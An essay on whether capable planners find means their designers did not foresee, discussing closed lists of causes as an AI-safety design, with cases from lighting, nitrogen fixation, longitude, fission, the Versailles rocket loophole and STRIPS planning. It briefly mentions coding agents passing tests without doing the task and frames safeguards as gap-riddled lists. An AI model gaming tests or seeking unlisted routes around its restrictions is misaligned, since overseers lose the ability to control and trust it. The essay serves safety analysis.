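# Whether capable planners find means their designers did not foresee

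## Ends, means and what makes a means unanticipated

A planner is any system that selects actions by their expected effect on some outcome. Chess programs, people and the language-model agents that now write software are all planners. Whoever builds or instructs a planner fixes the outcome, called the *end*, and usually has some means of reaching it in mind. A *means* is a course of action together with the causal mechanism by which it brings about the end. An *unanticipated means* is one the planner uses that its designers had not listed, or had listed and dismissed, when they fixed the design. Such means matter to AI safety because some designs rest on a *closed list of causes*. The designers list the ways a bad outcome could come about, block each one, and treat the outcome as impossible. Even if every block works, the outcome can still come about in a way missing from the list.

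### Three ways to cool a house

Suppose a householder in the 11th century wants his house cooler in summer. The means he lists are closing shutters against the sun, building thick walls and opening windows at night. A clever visitor could surprise him in more than one way.

The visitor might dig a channel from the river and let the water run over stone surfaces indoors. The householder already knew that river water is cold and that a channel will carry it, but he had never put the two together. Once he hears the plan, he can follow each step and see that it will work. A means of this kind is a *new combination*.

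The visitor might instead propose ice. The householder had considered ice but rejected it because he was sure that winter ice could not last until July. It can last that long in a deep, well-insulated pit, and the idea was already ancient, since Zimri-Lim, the ruler of Mari, ordered an ice house near the Euphrates around 1700 BC. Ice is a *dismissed method* here, meaning one that the householder thought of but rejected because of a wrong estimate.

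The visitor's last proposal is an air conditioner, an example from *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), an article on Arbital, a wiki with many entries on AI alignment. An air conditioner heats a fluid by compressing it, releases that heat outdoors, then cools the fluid by letting it expand inside the house. A person of the 11th century who saw only a sketch of the machine would have no reason to think it cooled anything. To understand that it did, he would first have to learn how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. A means of this kind is an *unknown mechanism*.

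These grades matter to anyone who hopes to catch bad plans by reading them before they are carried out. Reviewers can recognise a new combination when they read it. They will also recognise a dismissed method, but they may approve it because they still believe it does nothing. If a plan relies on an unknown mechanism, they will read the plan without seeing what it is for.

"Unanticipated" always means unanticipated by particular people at a particular date. From southern Spain to northern India, builders have cooled houses with the salsabil, a fountain that spreads water in a thin sheet so that it evaporates. Running water through the house is a standard method for a builder raised in that tradition, but an invention for the householder above. The date matters just as much. William Cullen demonstrated artificial refrigeration in Glasgow in 1748, and Willis Carrier built the first electrical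 air conditioning unit in 1902. Any list of ways to cool a house written today would probably begin with air conditioning. A report that some system did something unforeseen is therefore incomplete unless it identifies who failed to foresee it, since one engineer on a team may be familiar with a method that is missing from the list the team signed.

### Ends and means

Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) gives an everyday example of an end staying the same while the means change. A man wants chocolate, so he pockets his car keys to drive to the supermarket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, he takes the keys out of his pocket and orders a chocolate pizza instead. The keys and the drive had only *instrumental* value to him, which depends entirely on what a thing leads to. The chocolate, at least in this story, had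 *terminal* value, meaning he wanted it for itself.

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James took the pursuit of ends and the choice of means as the mark of mind.

The instrumental value an agent places on something depends on what the agent believes it will do. If a man thinks penicillin will cure his sister's pneumonia, he wants her to have it, and if he comes to think it will kill her, he will fight to keep it away from her, though his end is the same. A planner with a fixed end is therefore not committed to any particular means, unlike a machine that executes a fixed procedure. People overlook this because they store useful intermediate steps as if they were goals. Getting into the car is nearly always a good step towards driving to the shop, so it feels like something one wants. But nobody who wants to drive to the shop would open the car with a steam shovel, because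 the stored goal is a shortcut in the reasoning and stops applying when the way of reaching it would wreck the trip. A planner whose actual end was to be inside the car would not have this reason to avoid tearing the door off.

### The parts of a planner

A planner can be described by its available actions, its model of what each action causes, and its rule for choosing among them. The planner's end is part of that rule. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* writes the rule in terms of expected utility. Each outcome O has a number U(O) for how good it is. The expected utility of an action A is the sum, over all outcomes, of U(O) × P(O | A), where P(O | A) is the probability of O given A. The planner takes the action with the highest expected utility.

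In the case of the sister, "lives" scores 1 and "dies" scores 0. She lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. These probabilities are also the expected utilities, so the planner gives her penicillin.

A planner can find a means its designer did not foresee because it has a better model than he does or because it has an action he doesn't know about. Suppose the designer lists penicillin as an available action but thinks it useless, and puts the patient's chance of survival at 0.3 with or without it. A planner with the better model will give the drug, which will surprise him. Now suppose the model is the same as in the original case, but the planner can also give a drug unknown to the designer that raises the patient's chance of survival to 0.95. The planner will choose that drug instead, and the new means comes from the added action. The planner's end is the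 same in both versions.

The same distinction applies to the cooling examples. The ice pit was unanticipated because of an error in the model, since the householder knew of the action but misjudged its effect. The river channel was missing from the action set, because an "action" in this scheme can be a whole sequence of steps and nobody lists every sequence. Ten basic steps allow a million different six-step plans. The air conditioner usually requires additions to both the model and the action set, first new physics and then new things to build with it.

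Economists have studied the same distinction as "growing awareness". Karni and Vierø, in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model a decision maker who discovers new acts, new consequences, or new links between acts and consequences. New acts and consequences enlarge the set of possibilities the decision maker can conceive of, while a new link gives some probability to something already in that set that the person had treated as impossible. If a consequence is new to the designer, the designer cannot have told the planner how bad it is, so the planner may pursue its end by a means whose side effects its instructions don't cover.

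Whether a planner finds unanticipated means also depends on how much of the world it models. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* contrasts a chess program, which forecasts only what happens on the board, with a person who can win prize money at chess, use it to rent a car, and drive the car to get milk. A general planner can likewise start with something unrelated to milk, which a designer who lists only milk-related means will not foresee.

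In many systems nobody can identify the three parts. A program that has learned the video game Pong by trial and error may not predict what happens when it moves the paddle, and may just repeat what won before. Arbital calls such systems pseudoconsequentialist and includes natural selection among them, which produced spiders that weave webs as if someone had planned how to catch flies. These systems can also reach new means, when a variation happens to succeed and training or selection keeps it. A planner with an explicit model can, in principle, use a means that nothing has ever tried, without first needing it to succeed by chance.

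### Finding a means, using it, and doing harm

Discussions of surprising machine behaviour often conflate three questions: whether the planner can find a means, whether it will use that means, and whether the means is bad. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* separates them with a small formal scheme. A programmer gives an AI a criterion U because, among the options he has considered, the one that scores best on U also does well by his own standard of goodness, V. The AI searches a larger set, which includes an option that he never considered and that scores higher on U than any he did. This is a problem only if the new option does much worse on V.

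Each question has its own condition in that scheme. The planner can find a means if it is among the options the planner searches. The planner has a reason to use the means if it scores higher on U. The means is bad if it scores low on V. In the house example, U rises as the indoor temperature falls. Diverting the whole river through the ground floor may score higher on U than the shutters and may ruin the furniture, which would make it score low on V. A heat pump may also score higher on U than the shutters, and it would please the owner, though it is as much of a surprise as the river.

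Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, writing that an unexpected strategy need not be an unacceptable one. It may meet both the formal criterion and the intended requirements, or it may score well by exploiting the lack of a constraint that someone forgot to write down. An unexpected action also does not prove that the system has acquired a different objective. Greater capability helps a system find useful solutions, but also exploits that a weaker system would have missed. Coding agents that pass their tests without doing the task are using exploits of this kind.

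A planner may also find a means without using it. Sienicki and Sienicki prove that if a planner gains options without giving anything up, and its old options keep their value, the best value it could attain cannot fall. That value may not rise either, because an old option may still be the best. The result concerns an ideal chooser, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that an idealised incentive does not show that a trained system will act on it. A learned system may fail to use an option it has gained, and permissions and other safeguards may also block that option.

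The same paper also calculates a limit on the harm from a closed list. Suppose U and V share a scale and never differ by more than ε, whatever the planner does. Let *b* be the best option by V, and let *c* be the option the planner chooses because it is best by U. Then V(*b*) ≤ U(*b*) + ε ≤ U(*c*) + ε ≤ V(*c*) + 2ε, where the middle step holds because *c* is best by U. The designers therefore lose at most 2ε by letting the planner optimise their imperfect criterion, which is a small loss if ε is small.

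But the bound has to hold for every option the planner can take. Designers can check U against V only on the options they have thought of, and a discrepancy that is tiny across their list may be enormous one step outside it. I.e. the reassurance runs out exactly where unanticipated means begin. (The bound is also no help if V itself leaves out something that matters.)

### Rich domains and uncontainable agents

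How easily a planner can find means its designers did not list depends on the domain it works in. In tic-tac-toe, a person can learn perfect play, after which even a perfect opponent can do no better than draw. A domain is *rich*, relative to some observer, when it is too large and irregular for the observer to work out all the best strategies, and the observer also understands it too poorly to set firm limits on what can happen. Chess as a set of rules meets only the first condition, because nobody can survey all the good lines but everybody knows that a bishop stays on its colour. Chess in a room with a live opponent meets both, since a player could distract the opponent, move a piece while he looks away, or bribe the referee. Even tic-tac-toe is rich in that setting because, as Yudkowsky notes, every game and every computer is part of the real world.

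The real world does have firm limits. Chemists know enough to say that no mixture of non-radioactive reagents will turn lead into gold, however ingenious the person mixing them. Whether a domain is rich must therefore be argued case by case.

An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain, relative to an observer, when the observer cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind. Yudkowsky gives the example of a novice playing a strong chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but it is easily cognitively containable in the wider world because he knows it will not reach out and knock over the board.

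This condition usually comes from superior intelligence. Anyone who could predict each move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play at least as well by making those moves. But a program that is worse than people overall can still surprise them if it searches a part of the space that they handle badly. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms are of this second kind. If he is right, they show less about intelligence than the people telling them often suppose.

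The air-conditioner case is an example of *strong* cognitive uncontainability. The agent's best strategies rely on facts the observer lacks, so he would not recognise that they work even if he saw them. Such an agent produces unknown mechanisms. A new combination requires only ordinary uncontainability, and a dismissed method requires neither kind, because the observer had already considered the strategy but misjudged its value.

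### A weak thesis and a strong one

The claim that capable planners find means their designers did not foresee has a weak and a strong form, neither of which is about whether those means are harmful. The weak thesis is that in a rich domain a capable planner will find *some* unanticipated means. The strong thesis is that the means it *prefers* will usually be unanticipated, and more often so as its capability grows.

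The weak and strong theses need different evidence. A few well-documented cases can give the weak thesis substantial support. The strong thesis is about frequency, so it needs a count of ordinary tasks in which the planner did what everyone expected, and collections of surprising anecdotes leave those tasks out. It also has to account for cases where the standard means is best. On most days, for example, the supermarket is the best place to buy chocolate, and a far cleverer shopper would drive there too. People have spent a long time improving the standard means to common ends, and having more options does not guarantee a better one. Yudkowsky and others argued between 2008 and 2016 that advanced planners would still find means beyond those people had listed.

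Two ambiguities could make the strong thesis look truer or falser than it is. The first is how finely to describe a means. No novice foresees the exact moves by which a chess program beats him, so every win is unanticipated and the thesis is trivial if a means is described move by move, whereas every win is anticipated if the means is described as "it will checkmate me by legal moves". A sensible way to distinguish means is by causal mechanism, so that two courses of action count as the same means if they bring about the end in the same way. The second ambiguity is in "as its capability grows". The relevant capability is relative to that of the people who write the list, who can also study or use a planner of their own to lengthen it.

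Even if only the weak thesis is true, a design that relies on a closed list can fail, because the list may omit a means that the planner would use and that would cause harm. If the strong thesis is true, missing entries would be normal, and adding them one at a time would be a poor way to repair the list.

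## New means to old ends in the history of technology

For centuries people have wanted to have light after dark, grow grain for bread and find a ship's position at sea, and they have changed how they do each of these several times. In some cases experts at the time recorded the means they expected, so we can compare their lists with what worked.

### Light after dark

Lighting is the best-measured case. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*, Nordhaus (1994) wanted to measure living standards across centuries in which nearly everything people buy had changed. He chose light because illumination had stayed the same. A lumen-hour is the light that a source of one lumen gives off in an hour, whether a wick or a filament produces it. For the ancient sources, he took his own measurements in his dining room with a primitive oil lamp and a light meter, as he told Goldstein and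 Kestenbaum of the American broadcaster NPR.

Nordhaus then worked out how long a person had to labour for 1,000 lumen-hours, which a modern bulb gives in about an hour. HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* lists his results. People in the Palaeolithic needed 58 hours, most of it spent gathering wood. The figure was 5.4 hours in 1800 and 13 minutes in 1900, and by 1992 it was less than half a second. The efficiency of the sources rose as follows:

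| Source | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Open fire | 0.002 |
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Spermaceti (whale wax) candle | 0.10 |
| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 |

Most of the gain came from changing the light source. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* gives British figures, based on a different estimate, in which candles improved less than threefold between 1700 and 1900, from 28 to 80 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour. By 2000, when all British lighting was electric, the average was 25,000.

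A London candle maker asked in 1780 how to get cheaper light would have thought of better wicks, cleaner tallow and perhaps mirrors. Gas lighting was a new combination that would have surprised him, but he could have followed it, since hot coal gives off a gas, the gas burns, and a pipe will carry it. A glowing filament in a glass bulb would have been an unknown mechanism to him because he had never encountered an electric current. The light-emitting diode is a purer example of an unknown mechanism. In its crystal, electrons fall across a fixed energy gap and release the difference as light. Henry Round noticed such a glow in a silicon carbide crystal in 1907, when physicists still lacked the theory to explain it.

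### Nitrogen for wheat

Wheat needs "fixed" nitrogen, which is combined with other elements as ammonia or nitrate, and can't use the nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned the British Association for the Advancement of Science that the wheat supply was about to fall short. In his *Address of the President before the British Association*, he counted 516.5 million bread-eaters who needed 2,324 million bushels a year. The last harvest had yielded 1,921 million, and he saw hardly any new land to grow the rest on.

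In *The Wheat Problem*, the book he made from the address, Crookes calculated how much wheat yields would have to rise if the land under wheat could not expand. He estimated that in thirty years the world would need 3,260 million bushels from 163 million acres, or 20 bushels an acre instead of 12.7. Trials at Rothamsted, an English experimental farm, suggested that each extra bushel took about 23 pounds of sodium nitrate, so farmers would need another 12 million tons of it every year. The only large deposits were in Chile, and at that rate they would last no more than four years.

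Crookes rejected the other sources of nitrogen he knew. Gasworks produced too little ammonia, the guano was nearly gone, land sown too often with clover turned barren, and nobody had a general method for turning sewage into fertiliser. He hoped instead to use nitrogen from the air. A strong electric arc makes nitrogen burn, which yields nitric acid, and from an experiment by Lord Rayleigh he calculated that making a ton of nitrate would take 14,000 kilowatt-hours. With cheap power from Niagara Falls, a ton would cost at most £5, against £7 10s. for Chilean nitrate.

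Crookes was right that chemists would take nitrogen from the air, but the electric arc could not have produced enough. He thought Niagara alone could power the whole supply. By his own figures, making 12 million tons of nitrate a year would take about 19 million kilowatts of continuous power, more than three times what the entire river could deliver over its full drop.

Chemists solved the problem by combining nitrogen with hydrogen directly. One volume of nitrogen and three of hydrogen make two volumes of ammonia, so high pressure favours the product. Heat speeds up the reaction but also breaks the ammonia apart. Fritz Haber's early experiments, at about 1,000 °C and ordinary pressure, produced only traces of ammonia, according to the Nobel *Award ceremony speech*. The encyclopedia entry *Haber, Fritz* adds that Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading chemist of the time, had already failed at the synthesis.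 Walther Nernst, another leading chemist, publicly attacked Haber's results in 1907 and gave up the method as technically impracticable. Haber and his colleague Robert Le Rossignol carried on, and with better catalysts they made it work at 150 to 200 atmospheres and about 500 °C, according to the Nobel Foundation's biography, *Fritz Haber*.

Carl Bosch had to turn Haber's ammonia synthesis into an industrial process at the German chemical firm BASF. Bosch (1932), in *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, recalls that there was no existing plant to use as a model. One of Haber's two best catalysts was osmium, and the whole world had only a few kilograms of it. Bosch's laboratory ran 24 small reactors day and night for years, carried out about 20,000 tests and settled on iron mixed with small amounts of other substances. Then the first production tubes burst after 80 hours.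 Bosch, who had trained as a metallurgist, examined the steel under a microscope and found that hot hydrogen had soaked into it and removed the carbon that gave it strength, leaving it brittle. The metals he first tried as a protective layer either broke down too or let the hydrogen through.

Bosch stopped trying to keep hydrogen out of the steel. The reactor wall had both sealed in the gas and withstood the pressure, and he gave these jobs to separate parts. A thin lining of soft steel sealed in the gas. It still became brittle, but it could not burst because a strong outer jacket supported it. The little hydrogen that seeped through the lining escaped through holes in the jacket before it could do any damage. Bosch remarked that the solution was simple. Any competent engineer could have checked it on paper, so it was a new combination of known ideas, but his team found it only after several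 other repairs had failed. The first full plant opened at Oppau in 1913. A year later Germany was at war and cut off from Chilean nitrate, and the same process supplied nitrogen for explosives.

Crookes's judgement about land proved wrong even sooner than his judgement about the arc. In the 1917 edition of *The Wheat Problem* he reported an average harvest of 3,233 million bushels for 1901–10, nearly the amount he had said the world would need by the late 1920s. Yields had risen only from 12.7 to 13 bushels an acre. Farmers had grown the extra wheat mainly by ploughing more land, much of it in countries where he had thought the room for expansion was limited. This old method was enough for a decade without synthetic ammonia, which was not yet on sale.

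### Longitude at sea

The earth turns one degree every four minutes, so a navigator who knows both his local time and the time at Greenwich can work out how far east or west he is. Navigators could read local time from the sun, but until the 18th century they had no good way to know the time at Greenwich.

When Parliament took up the problem of finding longitude at sea in 1714, Isaac Newton gave evidence on the possible solutions. One was "a Watch to keep time exactly", but he said nobody had yet made one that could do so despite a ship's motion, changes in heat and damp, and differences in gravity between latitudes. Shipping Wonders of the World reprints his words. The other methods he described relied on observing the moon or the moons of Jupiter.

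Parliament then offered up to £20,000 for any method that found longitude to within half a degree. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Board of Longitude Explorers* transcribes the preamble of the Act, which describes the existing methods as "true in Theory, though very Difficult in Practice" and acknowledges that others "may be Invented hereafter". Parliament set a goal and a test for it but did not specify a method. Half a degree of longitude equals two minutes of time, so on a forty-day voyage a watch could gain or lose no more than three seconds a day.

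Most experts expected to find longitude at sea by astronomy. Newton told the Admiralty in the 1720s that no watch could recover a ship's longitude once the crew had lost it. John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, spent decades removing the obstacles Newton had described. He compensated for heat and cold by joining a strip of brass to a strip of steel. Brass expands more than steel, so the joined strip bends as the temperature changes, and he used the bend to adjust the balance spring. His fourth timekeeper, a large watch, had a balance that beat five times a second, too fast for the roll of a ship to disturb it much. After 81 days on a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62, the watch was about five seconds out, after correcting for the amount it was known to gain or lose each day.

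Astronomers were slow to accept Harrison's watch. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, reported that it had not kept time well enough to satisfy the Longitude Act. Harrison accused him of suppressing facts in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* (1767). Maskelyne's method, which took Greenwich time from the moon's distance to certain stars, also worked by then, and many ships used it for decades because good timekeepers were expensive.

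Conway Morris points out that Newton had put a watch at the head of his list of ways to find longitude. People often tell the story as if an outsider had an idea the experts could not imagine. If we distinguish means by their causal mechanism, the experts of 1714 had anticipated the clock but underrated its chances. They had not anticipated some of the parts inside it, and the bimetallic strip is the best example.

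### Energy from the atom

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association that talk of using atomic energy was "moonshine". Badash (1986) prints the remark with its qualifier, "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a cable in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, omitted the qualifier and reported that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

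Rutherford was right about the means he knew. Experimenters were firing protons at nuclei, and nearly all the protons missed because nuclei are very small and repel them. The apparatus consumed far more energy than the few hits released.

The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London. In his recollections, *England 1933*, he describes thinking over Rutherford's remark as he walked the streets that autumn and realizing how a chain reaction might work. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron only the year before. A neutron has no charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the two could trigger two more reactions, which could trigger four, and the process would sustain itself without an accelerator.

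Szilard did not know of any such element. The patent he filed in 1934 relied mainly on beryllium and on particles made of several neutrons stuck together, and the device it described would not have worked. He was missing the fact that a uranium nucleus can split into two large pieces when it absorbs a neutron, releasing energy and more neutrons. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for this process, called fission, in Berlin at the end of 1938. Even then, Enrico Fermi's first response to the idea of a chain reaction was "Nuts!", by which he meant a probability of about 10%, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Fermi ran the first self-sustaining reaction under a Chicago grandstand in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech (Wattenberg 1993, *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*).

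In 1933 nobody, including Szilard, knew how a uranium reactor could work, and nobody could have worked it out from the known facts. The missing fact, that uranium nuclei can split, had to come from an experiment. Fermi did such an experiment in Rome in 1934, when he bombarded uranium with neutrons. He split nuclei without realising it, because he took the products for new elements heavier than uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that year that the nucleus might have broken into large fragments, but physicists paid no attention. A better reader of the same data might have recognised fission then, four years before it was discovered. How much a planner gains from reasoning well therefore depends on how many such facts are already in the evidence but unnoticed, which is hard to estimate in advance.

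### A treaty that left out rockets

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 is a clear historical case of a closed list. The victors of the First World War wanted a Germany too weak to attack its neighbours. They capped its army at 100,000 men, prohibited tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas, and restricted heavy guns, but they did not mention rockets.

EBSCO's *German V-1 and V-2 Weapons Are Deployed* says the Treaty of Versailles did not ban rockets because its drafters had never dreamt of rocket weapons. That can't be the whole explanation, because European armies had fired rockets at cities and ships a century earlier and had given them up once guns became more accurate. Anyone who remembered this would have considered the rocket obsolete. The long-range liquid-fuel rocket was a new version of a weapon that every artillery officer had heard of.

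Walter Dornberger, who later headed the German army's rocket programme, writes in *The German V-2* (1963) that the army was looking for a superior weapon that the Treaty of Versailles did not prohibit. In 1932 he visited a club of amateur rocket builders on the edge of Berlin and hired one of them, Wernher von Braun. Ten years later their team made the first successful launch of the A4, which the Propaganda Ministry afterwards named the V-2. Neufeld, in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, calls it the world's first ballistic missile. It could carry about a ton of explosive some 300 kilometres, more than twice the range of the biggest gun of the First World War.

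The omission of rockets from the Treaty of Versailles had a modest effect. It gave the rocket programme a lawful start when the German army was still trying to look compliant. But the army also trained tank crews and pilots in secret in the Soviet Union, so the prohibitions failed on listed weapons too. Hitler repudiated the military clauses in 1935, seven years before the A4 flew, and Germany lost the war despite the rocket. Still, the effect is what one would expect when people with a strong motive read a list of prohibitions and look for what is missing.

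Parliament in 1714 had an easier task than the Allies because it could directly test whether a method of finding longitude worked, by trying it on a voyage to the West Indies and checking the result. The Allies could only wait to see whether Germany was too weak to attack, so they listed things that inspectors could count.

### How much the cases prove

Together these cases are good evidence for the weak thesis, that capable searchers find some unlisted means. The strong thesis depends on how often the preferred means is unlisted, and the cases provide little evidence of that because people remember cases like these for their surprises.

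A fair count would also include the ends for which the old means stayed best. Bakers still raise bread with yeast, and tailors still sew with needles. Even lighting improved slowly for most of its history. Nordhaus, in a passage reprinted by AIER, an American economic research institute, puts the growth in lighting efficiency at 0.04% a year from Babylonian lamps to the candles of the early 19th century, and at 3.5% a year from 1800 to 1992. A Roman who listed torches, oil lamps and candles would have had a nearly complete list of light sources for well over a thousand years. The list would then have become useless within about a century, and he could not have predicted that from its long success.

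The count would also need to include failures, because most attempts at a new means don't work and histories of technology usually leave them out. The longitude reward, for example, attracted so many bad proposals that Hogarth drew a madhouse inmate sketching longitude schemes on the wall, as Conway Morris describes.

These searches also took whole societies decades. Harrison's watch came 47 years after the Act, and Bosch says that the high-pressure processes occupied hundreds of scientists. These cases therefore don't show that one planner could do the same quickly. But societies search inefficiently. Noddack's suggestion was in print for four years while the people who needed it ignored it. A single planner that had read and remembered everything would avoid some of those delays, though it would still have to wait for experiments.

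### Inventions that several people made at once

Two or more people have often independently found a means that surprised the experts. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including the calculus and the telephone. *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (Merton, 1961) reports on 264 multiple discoveries that Merton had studied with Elinor Barber, of which 179 had two discoverers and the rest had more. Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many apparent exceptions arose because a second researcher stopped work on hearing that someone else had already made the discovery.

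If Merton is right, designers could fill some of the gaps in their list by asking more people, but this has limits because independent inventors tend to reach the same invention within a few years of each other, once the ingredients are available. Joseph Swan in England and Thomas Edison in America both had working carbon-filament lamps around 1879, but a survey of every lamp maker in Europe in 1780 would have found neither lamp. Multiples also suggest that capable searchers who want an end are quite likely to find a new means to it once the parts exist, which counts in favour of the weak thesis.

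### Rising effort and recombination

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) compared the growth that research produces with the number of researchers it takes. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, and that research productivity across the American economy had halved about every 13 years. This is evidence against a simple version of the strong thesis. If each further improvement in the means to a well-studied end takes more research, a more capable planner may often find that the standard means is still the best it can achieve with the resources it has.

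"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports falling research productivity, but most of its detailed cases, such as chips, crop yields and deaths from particular diseases, track steady progress on one measure. A similar study of candles in 1780 would have correctly found the same decline, but it would not have helped readers foresee gas lighting. Rising research costs along a known line may even push researchers to look for another one.

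Patents give some idea of how often new means are completely unfamiliar. *Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky, Bettencourt and Lobo, 2015) analysed American patents from 1790 to 2010 using the codes the patent office assigns to the technologies in each invention. New codes have become much rarer over time, while new combinations of existing codes have kept appearing at a steady rate. This suggests that most inventions combine known technologies in new ways.

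This is fairly encouraging for someone who reviews plans, but it doesn't help someone who has to write the list beforehand. The codes are also a crude measure, because an office can file an invention under familiar headings even when it depends on a fact that was new to science. Rarity is a poor guide to importance, since a few new components, such as the transistor, account for many of the later combinations.

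### Perpetual motion

People have tried for at least eight centuries to build a perpetual motion machine, which would do work forever without any source of energy, and nobody has found a way. In the 13th century Villard de Honnecourt drew a wheel with mallets hinged around its rim so that those on the falling side swung outwards. A weight farther from the axle turns a wheel more strongly, so the mallets on the falling side should keep the wheel turning. They don't, because the same hinges leave more mallets on the rising side at any moment, and over a full turn the two effects cancel.

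Inventors tried to build perpetual motion machines with magnets, water and springs, and in 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine such machines. The Academy was relying on a long run of failures and had no proof that the machines were impossible. The proof came in the 1840s, when several physicists independently arrived at the conservation of energy. That law rules out perpetual motion machines that use any mechanism, including those that nobody has thought of.

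Conservation of energy rules out a machine with no source of energy, but not one whose source the observer has overlooked. In the 1760s James Cox, a London jeweller, built a clock that ran without winding and exhibited it as perpetual motion. It drew its power from changes in the weather, which moved the mercury in a large barometer and so lifted the clock's weights. The clock would still have suited a customer who only wanted one that never needed winding. Rutherford, as he said himself, based his verdict on atomic energy only on his knowledge of the methods then in use, not on a physical law.

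## Planning programs and evolved designs, 1957–2002

Historians have to piece together from speeches which means Newton and Crookes thought possible, because neither man had to list them all. With the first AI planners, anyone can check exactly which means a program could use, because its programmers had to type in each action it could consider and everything that action would change. Cruder searches that later ran on real electronics found means that nobody had typed in.

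### Means-ends analysis and STRIPS

In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon started work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which they hoped would tackle many kinds of problem with a single method, *means-ends analysis*. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an operator (an action it has a description of) that reduces differences of that kind. If it can't apply the operator yet, it makes meeting the missing conditions its next goal and repeats the procedure. A traveller twenty miles from the airport reasons the same way. A taxi would cover the distance, but he needs a phone to call one, so he looks for his phone.

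Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute adopted this strategy for a program that would plan for a robot. *STRIPS* (1971) represents the robot's surroundings as a *world model*, a collection of logical statements. The program looks for a sequence of operators that turns the initial model into one in which it can prove the goal.

In a technical note with the same title, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explain why they did not use exhaustive search. A program could apply every available operator to the starting model, then to each result, until it reached the goal, but with many operators the tree of models would grow too large to search. Means-ends analysis keeps the tree small by skipping operators that aren't relevant to a difference between the current model and the goal. It therefore considers fewer odd plans than an exhaustive search would.

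Each STRIPS operator has a name, preconditions that must hold before the planner can apply it, and two lists of effects. The *add list* contains the statements that become true, and the *delete list* contains those the planner can no longer rely on. Everything else in the model stays the same.

Nilsson and Fikes adopted this last assumption because of the *frame problem*, the problem of representing what an action leaves unchanged. In an earlier system by Cordell Green, the programmer had to write separate axioms for what stayed the same, such as one stating that objects stay put when the robot moves. The program might then have to prove after every move that a box was still in its place. STRIPS avoids this work by assuming that nothing changes unless an operator lists the change.

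The monkey-and-bananas problem is a standard exercise for such planners. A monkey is on the floor at place A, a box is at C, and bananas hang out of reach at B. The encyclopedia entry *Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver* writes the starting model as At(A), Level(low), BoxAt(C) and BananasAt(B), and the goal as Have(bananas). Four operators are enough to solve it:

| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
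|---|---|---|---|
| Go(x, y) | At(x), Level(low) | At(x) | At(y) |
| Push(x, y) | At(x), BoxAt(x), Level(low) | At(x), BoxAt(x) | At(y), BoxAt(y) |
| Climb(x) | At(x), BoxAt(x), Level(low) | Level(low) | Level(high) |
| Grab(x) | At(x), BananasAt(x), Level(high) | BananasAt(x) | Have(bananas) |

The planner begins with the difference between the start and the goal, which is that the monkey has no bananas. Only Grab adds Have(bananas), and the bananas are at B, so the planner chooses Grab(B). For that the monkey must be at B and high up. Climb(B) would raise the monkey, but it needs the monkey and the box to be at B already. Push(C, B) would bring both of them there, but the monkey has to be at C first. Go(A, C) takes the monkey to C, and its preconditions hold at the start. The planner can now run the whole chain forwards:

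| Step | World model afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | At(A), Level(low), BoxAt(C), BananasAt(B) |
| Go(A, C) | At(C), Level(low), BoxAt(C), BananasAt(B) |
| Push(C, B) | At(B), Level(low), BoxAt(B), BananasAt(B) |
| Climb(B) | At(B), Level(high), BoxAt(B), BananasAt(B) |
| Grab(B) | At(B), Level(high), BoxAt(B), Have(bananas) |

BananasAt(B) remains true through the first three steps only because none of those operators deletes it. In a real room, the bananas might fall, or a second monkey might take them.

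### What a planner with a fixed list can find

A person can solve a problem with four operators and three places by hand. But if a planner can choose among ten actions at each of twelve steps, there are 10^12 possible sequences. Someone who read one sequence per second without stopping would need nearly 32,000 years to read them all. Preconditions rule out many of these, but in a large problem far too many remain for anyone to review.

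A planner of this kind can therefore easily produce a new combination of steps that the designer knows. It can also use a method the designer dismissed, if he typed in an action he considered pointless. But it cannot produce a mechanism unknown to him. The monkey will never throw a shoe at the bananas or shake the rope they hang from, because no operator has those effects. Faster hardware would only get through the same 10^12 sequences sooner.

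This limit lets a designer prove that the planner cannot reach certain outcomes. If no operator adds Have(keys), no plan of any length ends with the monkey holding the keys. The closed list of causes guarantees this even if the planner searches perfectly.

But the proof is about the world model. Nilsson and Fikes distinguish an operator, which the program uses in planning, from the routine that actually moves the robot. The routine for pushing a box may also catch a cable and pull over a lamp, and the planner would have no record of it. The list restricts only the effects the planner can aim at, so its actions can have others.

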